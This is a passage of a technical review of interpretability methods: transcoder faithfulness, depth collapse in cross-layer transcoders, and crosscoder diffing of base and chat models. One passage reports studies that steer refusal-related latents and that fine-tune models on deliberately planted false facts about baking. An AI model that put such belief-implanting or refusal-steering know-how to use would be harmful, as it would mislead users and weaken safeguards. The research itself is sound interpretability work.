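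The saving is only possible if the three ordinary latents switch off at p, and Olah found that their encoders had rotated to do this. For example, the first latent could read x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃ instead of x₁. This still gives x₁ when the other two numbers are zero, but gives −0.2 at p, which the ReLU turns into zero. However, if x₂ is −1 and the other numbers are zero, the latent is active at 0.6 when it should be off. Despite such errors, the rotation lowers the total training loss if the saving is large enough. In Olah's experiments, how often p was repeated, multiplied by the strength of the penalty on activity, determined whether the extra latent formed.

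| | True layer | Transcoder with the extra latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts at (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output at (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| Effect of x₁ on the outputs | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Effect of x₂ on the outputs | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Effect of x₃ on the outputs | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The table uses the illustrative weights above, and omitted values are zero. An analyst who compared the outputs at p would find no error, but would find one after changing x₁ slightly, because the transcoder changes all three outputs when only one should change.

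Olah notes that real networks probably memorise some inputs, and a latent for a memorised input would correctly describe the layer. To tell whether the layer memorised p, an analyst has to compare the latent with the layer, because the latent's activity and output at p are the same either way.

### Checking and training with the Jacobian

The last three rows of the table form the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. In a ReLU layer, it is the sum of each active neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Olah treats it as a natural way to compare mechanisms because it isn't affected by differences that don't matter. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights.

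The two Jacobians in the table, each flattened into a vector, have a cosine similarity of 0.58, although the outputs at p are identical.

Jacobian matching adds the difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The full matrices would take a lot of compute to calculate. Olah instead multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which has the same effect on average.

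In the toy model, this removed the extra latent but left the encoders of the three ordinary latents slightly rotated. A transcoder could also lower the new loss without becoming more faithful by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents change the Jacobian but are barely active, so they add little to an ordinary L1 penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the benefit of adding them.

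In superposition, a network might spread one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian in this case to contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. He considers the small ones a side effect that a transcoder should not copy, so he does not recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly. An analyst who finds a mismatch then has to decide whether the transcoder is wrong or has left out a side effect. Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in its claims.

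He also argues that because each transcoder replaces a single step and has to reproduce the true result of that step, its algorithm may not differ much from the model's. This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers at once.

### Faithfulness in language models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the degree to which a replacement responds to changes in its input as the original layer does. For very small changes, they measure it by the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the replacement and the original layer, averaged over inputs. In an 18-layer language model, transcoders seemed to become less faithful as their dictionaries grew.

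One cause is the transcoder's design, in which each active latent writes along one fixed direction. When the input changes slightly, the output can therefore change in at most as many independent directions as there are active latents. In the toy model, one latent had to replace a layer that responded in three directions. An MLP in a language model may respond in far more directions than a sparse transcoder has active latents.

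Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example of how a method's assumptions can shape a published mechanism. In their transcoders, addition appeared as a lookup table, with latents for single cases such as a 6 and a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. The lookup table may predict the right digit but omit the geometric structure that lets one rule work for many pairs of numbers.

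A mixture of linear transforms is an alternative to a transcoder in which each active part applies a whole linear map to the input. Its Jacobians matched the original layer's much better than a transcoder's did at the same L0. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures also had lower errors than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The conditions that activated the parts were about as interpretable as transcoder latents, but what the parts did to the input was harder to interpret. An analyst may therefore have to give up some simplicity to get a more faithful account.

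In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a Jacobian similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder and an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, and about 0.05 when they counted only the latents that matched no neuron. The 0.3 score is hard to judge on its own. In late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons scored about as high as the transcoder or higher. These neurons are part of the original layer, so their low score must come from leaving out the rest of it, and some of the transcoder's shortfall probably has the same cause. This does not explain the much lower score of the unmatched latents. The test covers only very small changes to the input, and they did not check whether larger interventions give the same result.

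*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and encourages each input latent to affect only a few output latents. The original MLP still computes the connection between them, so there is no substitute mechanism that could be wrong. But the method is biased towards sparse connections, which the MLP may not have.

### A layer whose parts are known

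Ordinary language models don't come with a list of true parts to check a dictionary against. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model that does. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP contains 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each position and sets the rest to zero, so its output is exactly a sum of at most eight known directions, one for each active neuron.

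The neurons were also fairly easy to interpret. A language model that read a description of a neuron could tell texts that activated it from texts that didn't with 86.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 66.7% for one with the same number of neurons but no limit on activity.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same middle-layer MLP. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, matching the true layer. For each true neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output direction, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the SAE's reconstruction error was 3.8 times the transcoder's. They repeated the comparison with other sparsity settings, using three random seeds for each.

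| Setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder cosine | SAE cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Limit shared across a batch, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Nested dictionaries, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better in every setting, but its advantage in error ranged from 1.5-fold to nearly 5-fold. Its absolute scores are less impressive, because a direction with a cosine of 0.709 to the true one captures only half of the true one's squared length. For comparison, the best of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24 with a given neuron. The transcoder's input directions, which determine when a latent is active, had an average cosine of only 0.564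 with the true ones.

The transcoder explained about 99% of the variance in the output but did not closely recover all the parts that produced it. Rare neurons may account for some of the difference, because they contribute little to the reconstruction error but count as much as common neurons in the average cosine similarity.

### Whether a sparse network is a fair test

Both methods assume that few latents are active at once, and this layer satisfies that assumption exactly. Korznikov and colleagues also gave both methods the correct dictionary size and, in the main test, the correct number of active latents. With an ordinary MLP, researchers have to guess these settings, and the true parts may not be sparse. The scores therefore probably overstate how well either method would recover the parts of an ordinary MLP.

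The shared assumption cannot explain why the transcoder outperformed the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the test should, if anything, favour the SAE, because its input is the same vector it has to reconstruct, and that vector is a sparse sum. The transcoder has to learn both which inputs activate each neuron and what each neuron writes.

However, the SAE has to identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping directions were added together to produce the MLP's output. Suppose the directions were random, eight were active at strength 1, and the encoder measured how far the output pointed along each one. The active latents would score about 1, but the highest-scoring inactive latent would reach nearly 0.7. In practice the strengths vary, so this kind of encoder would often miss the weaker active neurons. The transcoder avoids this problem because it takes the MLP's input, and a linear score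 of that input determines which neurons are active in the true layer. With the correct settings, the transcoder could copy the layer perfectly.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also performed better with settings that differed from the layer's. An exact architectural match is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but in every version, a linear score of the MLP's input still determined which latents were active, as in the true layer. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each MLP neuron instead multiplies two functions of the input, so a standard transcoder latent can only approximate it.

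Evidence from ordinary models supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Dunefsky and colleagues substituted SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models and measured how well the models still predicted text. At each level of sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better. However, the learning rate was chosen by testing only transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them.

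Korznikov and colleagues also trained a denser MLP, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on activity, to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons combined many of the original ones, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron mixed body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again", and expressions of time. Training an SAE and a transcoder on this copy would test them on a layer more like those in ordinary language models. Researchers could still compare their latents with the sparse neurons, but less exactly, because the copy has a normalised error of 0.078 and may have learned steps that the sparse MLP doesn't use.

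## Two accounts of one computation from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The per-layer transcoders described so far each model a single MLP, so a description built from them has to account for every layer separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in an early layer can supply part of the output of any later layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used this design to trace how a language model gets from a particular prompt to its next token. A later study found that this design can leave out steps that the original network takes.

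### Why latents write to several layers

Language models often repeat the same information across layers. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop newer information from outweighing it. Per-layer transcoders learn a similar latent at each layer where the information is repeated. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents.

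In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xₖ for the residual stream at layer k and ŷₗ for the predicted MLP output at layer l,

zₖ = JumpReLU(Wₖxₖ), ŷₗ = D₁ₗz₁ + D₂ₗz₂ + … + Dₗₗzₗ

where Dₖₗ holds the directions that the latents of layer k write to layer l. Training minimises the squared errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. One Copenhagen latent in an early layer can then do the work of the whole chain. In the comparison that Ameisen and colleagues report, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

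### Reading an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those that were easy for the original. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors that normalise the residual stream. The adjusted model matches the original's outputs exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of one latent on another's score becomes linear.

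An attribution graph is a drawing of these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

zₛ × wₛₜ

where zₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is what one unit of that activity adds to the score of t, summed over all the layers that s writes to in between. An analyst starts at the predicted token and follows the strongest edges back to the prompt. Because a full graph can have millions of edges, software first removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the prediction, and the analyst then groups similar latents by hand.

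Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One path led from Dallas latents through Texas latents to "Austin", and a shortcut bypassed Texas. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated California latents taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". In a replication by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of path in Gemma 2 2B. Cross-layer transcoders can therefore reveal intermediate steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts the Sacramento result as a partly independent check, since the original model produced the answer, but notes that the swapped latents still came from the transcoder.

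Ameisen and colleagues also identified a possible failure of the cross-layer transcoder. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. They write that if the original model does work this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

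### A two-step network rebuilt in one step

Georg Lange and colleagues tested this possibility on a network whose steps they knew. Their study, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), came out of SPAR, a research programme in AI safety. They set the network's weights by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1, and the first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

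e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This gives 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition does not complicate the test.

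Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the two layers perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second-layer latents took only e, f, g and h as input and were active only when the whole expression was true, like the real neuron. With enough latents and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer version had eight live latents, all in the first layer. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and set both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected a pair of equal inputs and cancelled the intermediate values for that pair.

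These eight latents work as a lookup table. An analyst reading the circuit from them would conclude that the network computes i directly from a, b, c and d, and that e, f, g and h are by-products. In the actual network, i depends entirely on e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer. Replacing several successive steps with one early step is called depth collapse. In Olah's absolute-value model, by contrast, the transcoder merged computations that ran in parallel within one layer.

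Because the reconstruction was perfect, comparing outputs on these 16 inputs could not have revealed the error. Some evaluations rely heavily on such comparisons. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) supports its claim of faithfulness by reporting that replacing late-layer activations for image patches changed only 2.5% of a vision model's predictions, a test that a lookup table could also pass.

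### Why extra output directions are almost free

A simplified lookup table shows where the saving comes from. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. Twelve such latents, one for each input on which at least one pair differs, are enough to reproduce every output.

| Description of the network | First-layer L0 | Second-layer L0 | Total L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
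| Its own neurons | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table in a per-layer transcoder | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table in a cross-layer transcoder | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The per-layer transcoder also benefits from a lookup table in the first layer, but it still needs a second-layer latent to produce i, which equals 1 on a quarter of the inputs. In the cross-layer version, the first-layer latents are already active and can write i without a second-layer latent. Lange and colleagues trained on standardised activations and got a different table, so these counts illustrate the incentive rather than their result.

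A TopK transcoder counts only active latents, so additional output directions cost it nothing. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does include them. For each latent it adds

λ tanh(c‖d‖z)

where d is a single long vector made by joining the latent's output directions for all layers, and c is a constant. If each direction has length 1, writing to n layers gives d a length of only √n. The tanh function also levels off at 1. With cz = 1, a latent that writes to one layer costs 0.76λ, and one that writes to nine layers costs 0.995λ. Nine separate latents, one per layer, would cost 6.85λ.

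Lange and colleagues suggested adding up the lengths of the separate directions, so that nine of them count as 9 instead of 3. They had not tested this, but a commenter on the study's online version tried it on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how L0 was spread over the layers. The tanh may be one reason. If the sum goes inside it, the penalty for a latent that writes to nine layers rises only from 0.995λ to 1.000λ, too little to discourage the shortcut much. They also proposed letting each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest jumps.

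Lookup tables need more latents as the number of cases grows. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, and 40 have about a trillion. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger networks, where a transcoder might have to keep the intermediate steps.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If the same incentive applies in language models, cross-layer transcoders should use more latents in early layers than per-layer ones do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens, about 10,000 latents per layer, and an average of 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders the number was similar across layers. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly too, by summing the losses of all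 layers, so neither joint training nor the activations explain the difference.

The difference could also arise without depth collapse. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to replace a chain of Copenhagen latents with a single one at the start of the chain, and this alone would move latents from later layers to earlier ones. Lange and colleagues admit that a latent for information that persists through ten layers can look the same as one that skips the computation in between.

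The test also requires a design in which L0 can vary between layers. The TopK cross-layer transcoders in the multi-group replication kept the same number of latents active in each layer, which would hide any shift towards the early layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies one shared limit across the layers, so the distribution of active latents is learned during training.

Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, prompts they wrote and ordinary sentences from the internet. They added up the positive edge weights by layer to see where the support for the predicted token came from. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose roughly evenly from layer to layer. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2, because different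 groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

In other cross-layer transcoders, important latents have appeared much later in the network. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. The latent with the strongest effect on the answer "18" was in layer 8 of 12, and many of the other latents that favoured larger numbers were also in later layers. Cross-layer transcoders therefore don't always show depth collapse, even on GPT-2 Small, where Lange and colleagues found signs of it.

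Some of these late latents still resembled entries in a lookup table. One contributed to the prediction only when the first year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in a number from 6 to 14. Earlier work on the same task had found neurons that compared numbers over a much wider range. Goodfire chose its latents from a single prompt about 1711, which favours latents specific to that year. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

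### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The MIT licence is a short legal text that accompanies a lot of free software. Gemma 2 2B has memorised it and, after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", predicts " sell" with a probability close to 100%. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model retrieves this word from memory alone or also uses its general knowledge of English.

With per-layer transcoders, they found two important groups of latents in late layers at the word "or". One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" or "bake". The "sell" group receives input from latents for the phrase "and/or" and for software licences. It also receives input directly from words in the MIT text, and this direct input may be the memorised part. The verb group receives input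 from the verbs in the list.

In the cross-layer graph, they again found a latent that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active at every comma in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, which identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. They found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs.

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
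|---|---|---|
| How the model predicts " sell" | General grammar suggests a present-tense verb, and other latents favour "sell" | Early token latents lead almost directly to "sell" |
| Role of memorisation | A correction added to general language processing | Nearly the whole mechanism |
| Role of generalisation | Active even in memorised text | Little or none |

These accounts suggest different behaviour on new text. If the per-layer account is right, changing how the model handles verb tense in general should change its completions of both the licence and unfamiliar lists. If the model only looks up the licence, the same change should affect its completion of the licence much less.

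Lange and colleagues tested the verb latents on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Pushing the model's activations modestly against these latents changed its prediction for the MIT licence from " sell" to " selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

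This is good evidence that the original model responds to these directions and that they affect verb tense in both memorised and new text. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces " sell", because changing a direction can affect the output even if the unmodified model relies mostly on another route. The latents also missed 9 of the 20 new lists, so they do not capture a completely general rule about verbs.

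Lange and colleagues call their evidence from language models preliminary, since nobody knows the true circuit. They allow that Gemma may use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the cross-layer account would be right and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Lange added in the comments that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which the team could not yet explain. The licence may therefore be an unusually hard case for cross-layer transcoders, and a poor guide to how often they omit steps elsewhere.

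General tests of faithfulness do not clearly favour per-layer transcoders either. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the original model and to each kind of replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. Both kinds matched the direction of the original model's effects about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then grew slightly faster.

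### Does faithfulness matter if the predictions are right?

In the comments, one reader asked for inputs on which the cross-layer account of the toy network gives the wrong output. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed this would be a useful test, perhaps in language models too, but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so matching outputs on every new input would not show that they work the same way.

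This holds in the toy network. Four latents in the simplified lookup table write to i, one for each combination that makes the expression true. Together they give the same i as the real network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including values neither transcoder was trained on. Outside this range, they can be wrong. For example, at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network gives i = 1 but the lookup table gives 0.

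An intervention shows the difference between the two accounts on an ordinary input. At (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. Setting e to zero before the second layer uses it lowers i to 0, but the lookup table predicts no change because its i does not depend on e. Either account is enough to predict the network's answers within the usual range, but someone who wants to edit the network needs to know about the second step.

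Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole expression, and asked whether it matters if the transcoder's circuit differs from the network's. Lange replied that a one-layer account can reconstruct the outputs perfectly but cannot be faithful to a network that works in two steps. He added that the transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

The same reader found the results on early layers convincing but thought the licence example might show only that one cross-layer transcoder had missed one latent. Lange answered that missing latents in the middle layers were the problem, that the training loss encourages such gaps, and that the team was working on more cases. The toy network and the argument about what the loss penalizes support the claim that training encourages gaps, but one example cannot show how often they occur. The two transcoders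 used for Gemma also came from different groups, so the missing latent could reflect other differences in training. Researchers could run a fairer test on the matched pair trained on GPT-2 by collecting, across many prompts, intermediate latents that affect the model's output and counting how many are missing from each transcoder.

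## Crosscoders and the concepts that chat training appeared to add

Researchers use crosscoders trained on two models for model diffing, the study of how further training has changed a model internally. The two are usually a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a chat model that developers made from it by fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches it to answer users. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so the changes may be few enough to list. The disputed finding is that a concept exists in only one of the two models.

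As in a crosscoder for several layers, each latent j has a single activity zⱼ, but here it has one direction per model. Training minimises

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The last term adds up the lengths of each latent's two directions. If a latent helps rebuild only the chat activations, any length in its base direction raises the loss without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that length to zero.

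Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's directions in the two models, the latents fell into three clear groups. Most had directions of similar length in both models, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own. The researchers expected these model-specific latents to show what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but could not readily interpret most of them.

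### How the penalty can make a concept look new

A concept that is absent from the base model should get a base direction of zero length, but a zero length does not prove that the concept is absent. Suppose a concept has strength c in one model, its latent has activity 1 whenever the concept is present, and u is the length of the latent's direction in that model. The model's share of the loss is

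(c − u)² + λu

Its slope, −2(c − u) + λ, is zero at u = c − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so the best choice is

u = max(0, c − λ/2)

The penalty shortens both lengths by the same amount, however strong the concept is in each model. With λ = 0.8, that amount is 0.4. A concept with strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model gets lengths of 0 and 0.6, so an analyst would report it as new.

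The table compares this with a penalty on the length of the vector made by joining the two directions. The last column is the usual measure of how specific a latent is to the chat model. It is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Latents above 0.9 count as chat-only.

| | Base | Chat | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
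| Penalty on the sum of the lengths | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Penalty on the joint length | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The joint penalty shrinks both lengths without changing their ratio. Anthropic's researchers chose the sum because it encourages latents to belong to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the joint version does not produce exclusive latents. In the simplified calculation, the joint penalty would still give a concept truly absent from one model a length of zero in that model. The sum may therefore have created some of the exclusive latents that researchers found with it.

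Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this error complete shrinkage. They also describe a second error, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both are active whenever the concept is present, they produce the same reconstruction as one shared latent. The penalty is also the same, because it adds the two lengths either way. The loss is therefore no lower with the shared latent, and an analyst who finds the pair would report that chat training had removed one concept and added another.

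### A test for concepts that are still in the base model

Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a method they call latent scaling. It takes a latent's activity and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best explains some target y over many inputs:

minimise Σᵢ ‖β zⱼ(xᵢ) d_chat,j − yᵢ‖²

To look for shrinkage, the researchers set the target to the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain. To look for decoupling, they set it to the crosscoder's reconstruction, because other latents may have contributed the concept to it. They compute β for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a chat-specific concept and near 1 for a shared one.

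In the example above, the other latents leave 0.3 unexplained in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The chat direction has length 0.6, so β is 0.5 for the base model and 1.67 for the chat model. The base-to-chat ratio is 0.3, which matches the true relative strength. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific only if this error ratio is below 0.2 and the corresponding reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so the latent in this example does not qualify.

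They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only based on relative length, but most of these failed the test. Some error ratios reached about 0.5, which is a sign of shrinkage. They also found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Decoupling would produce such pairs.

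Chat training may still have changed a concept that fails the test. Minder and colleagues also examined a smaller crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same models. Of its 265 chat-only latents, only 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95% of shared latents. Many of the others may be concepts that are present in both models but stronger in the chat model. An analyst could correctly report that chat training changed those concepts, but not that it added them. The cut-offs are also a choice, and a concept with almost a fifth of its chat strength in the base model could still pass.

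### Replacing the penalty with a limit

The fix was to train with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active latents across a batch and does not penalize length. Without that penalty, training no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of the limited active slots where a shared latent would use one. Both crosscoders in the table have about 100 active latents per position.

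| Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Variance explained | 84.4% | 87.6% |

Changing the sparsity rule removed 96% of the apparently new concepts, even though the crosscoders compared the same two models and reconstruction improved slightly. Most of the 134 that remained passed the latent-scaling test. Minder and colleagues found similar patterns in two Llama 3 models, so the problem is not unique to Gemma.

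They also conclude that BatchTopK finds more truly chat-specific latents than the L1 penalty does. They compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative length, and more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cut-off they tried. Most of those BatchTopK latents fall outside the chat-only group of 134, so the size of the chat-specific set depends on whether an analyst defines it by relative length or by latent scaling.

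### Which concepts survived

The surviving latents mostly concern what a chat assistant has to detect in a request. Minder and colleagues wrote pairs of similar prompts to check their interpretations. The table gives the highest activity of six latents on such pairs.

| Concept | Prompt that activates the latent | Similar prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False statement by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas: 48.0 | It is in Paris: 0 |
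| Question about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?": 57.1 | "When are people scared?": 15.7 |
| Information the model can't access | The current gold price: 52.4 | What determines the gold price: 0 |
| Request to rewrite | Rewrite a question about Bern: 68.8 | The question itself: 0 |
| Request for a summary | Summarise a passage: 100.6 | Critique the same passage: 16.7 |
| Request for detail | A detailed cake recipe: 82.2 | A one-sentence recipe: 0 |

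Several other latents concern refusal. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another showed the reverse. A third became active after the model had refused. These latents have error ratios close to zero, but the latent for questions about the model's experience has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, near the limit of 0.5. Other latents therefore account for a fair amount of its direction in the base model.

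### Interventions on the chat model

Minder and colleagues tested large sets of latents by adding their chat contributions to the base model's activations and running the modified activations through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, which is zero when the two are identical. Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and 78% over nine early tokens, with little difference between the two crosscoders.

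There is good evidence that relative length is informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder but misleading in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues split each set of 3,176 latents in half by relative length. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the early gap and the other half removed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the supposedly less chat-specific half removed more of the gap. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead of relative length gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK.

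This is weaker evidence for the 134 survivors, because half of the 3,176 latents is 1,588, almost twelve times as many. A control without a dictionary copied the chat model's activations only at the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. It did as well as the better half, or slightly better. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the template tokens, so some of the sets' effect may come from those positions.

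The paper reports steering experiments on two of the surviving latents, both related to refusal. When Minder and colleagues added the latent for harmful requests while the chat model processed "How do I make cheese?", the model first declined, citing complexity and safety. With the stereotype latent at five times its maximum, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to give an answer. The chat model evidently responds differently to these two directions, but the experiments do not show that ordinary refusals depend on them, or whether the base model would respond to them too.

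### Whether the base model lacked the concepts

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, because each latent has a single activation value for both models. If both models represent refusal along the same direction, but the chat model uses it on different inputs, one latent can't describe both. Among the 109 similar pairs from the L1 crosscoder, about 60% were active mainly in different contexts. For these pairs, chat training may have changed when the model uses a direction without creating a new one.

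In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) steered the original models as well as the fine-tuned ones. They studied ten models with narrow, deliberately trained changes, using a BatchTopK crosscoder with an added loss for the difference between the two models' activations. One model had learned false facts about baking. Its original version correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but said they do after the researchers added the direction the crosscoder had linked to fine-tuning. Such directions also produced the trained behaviour in the original model in several other cases.

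The later layers of the original model could therefore already turn this direction into the false answer. Steering can push activations somewhere they would not normally go, so this does not show that the original model ever used the direction without steering. Some of the original models were already chat models, so the experiment tests what "specific to fine-tuning" means more generally and does not settle whether the Gemma survivors were new.

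Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, where fine-tuning could not have added anything. No latent stood out, and those reserved for differences all scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths. This null test can show whether a method reports differences that don't exist, but it would miss complete shrinkage. A concept with strength 1.0 in both copies would shrink to 0.6 in both and still look shared. A null test for shrinkage would need two models with the same concepts at different strengths.

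### What the corrected crosscoder still prefers

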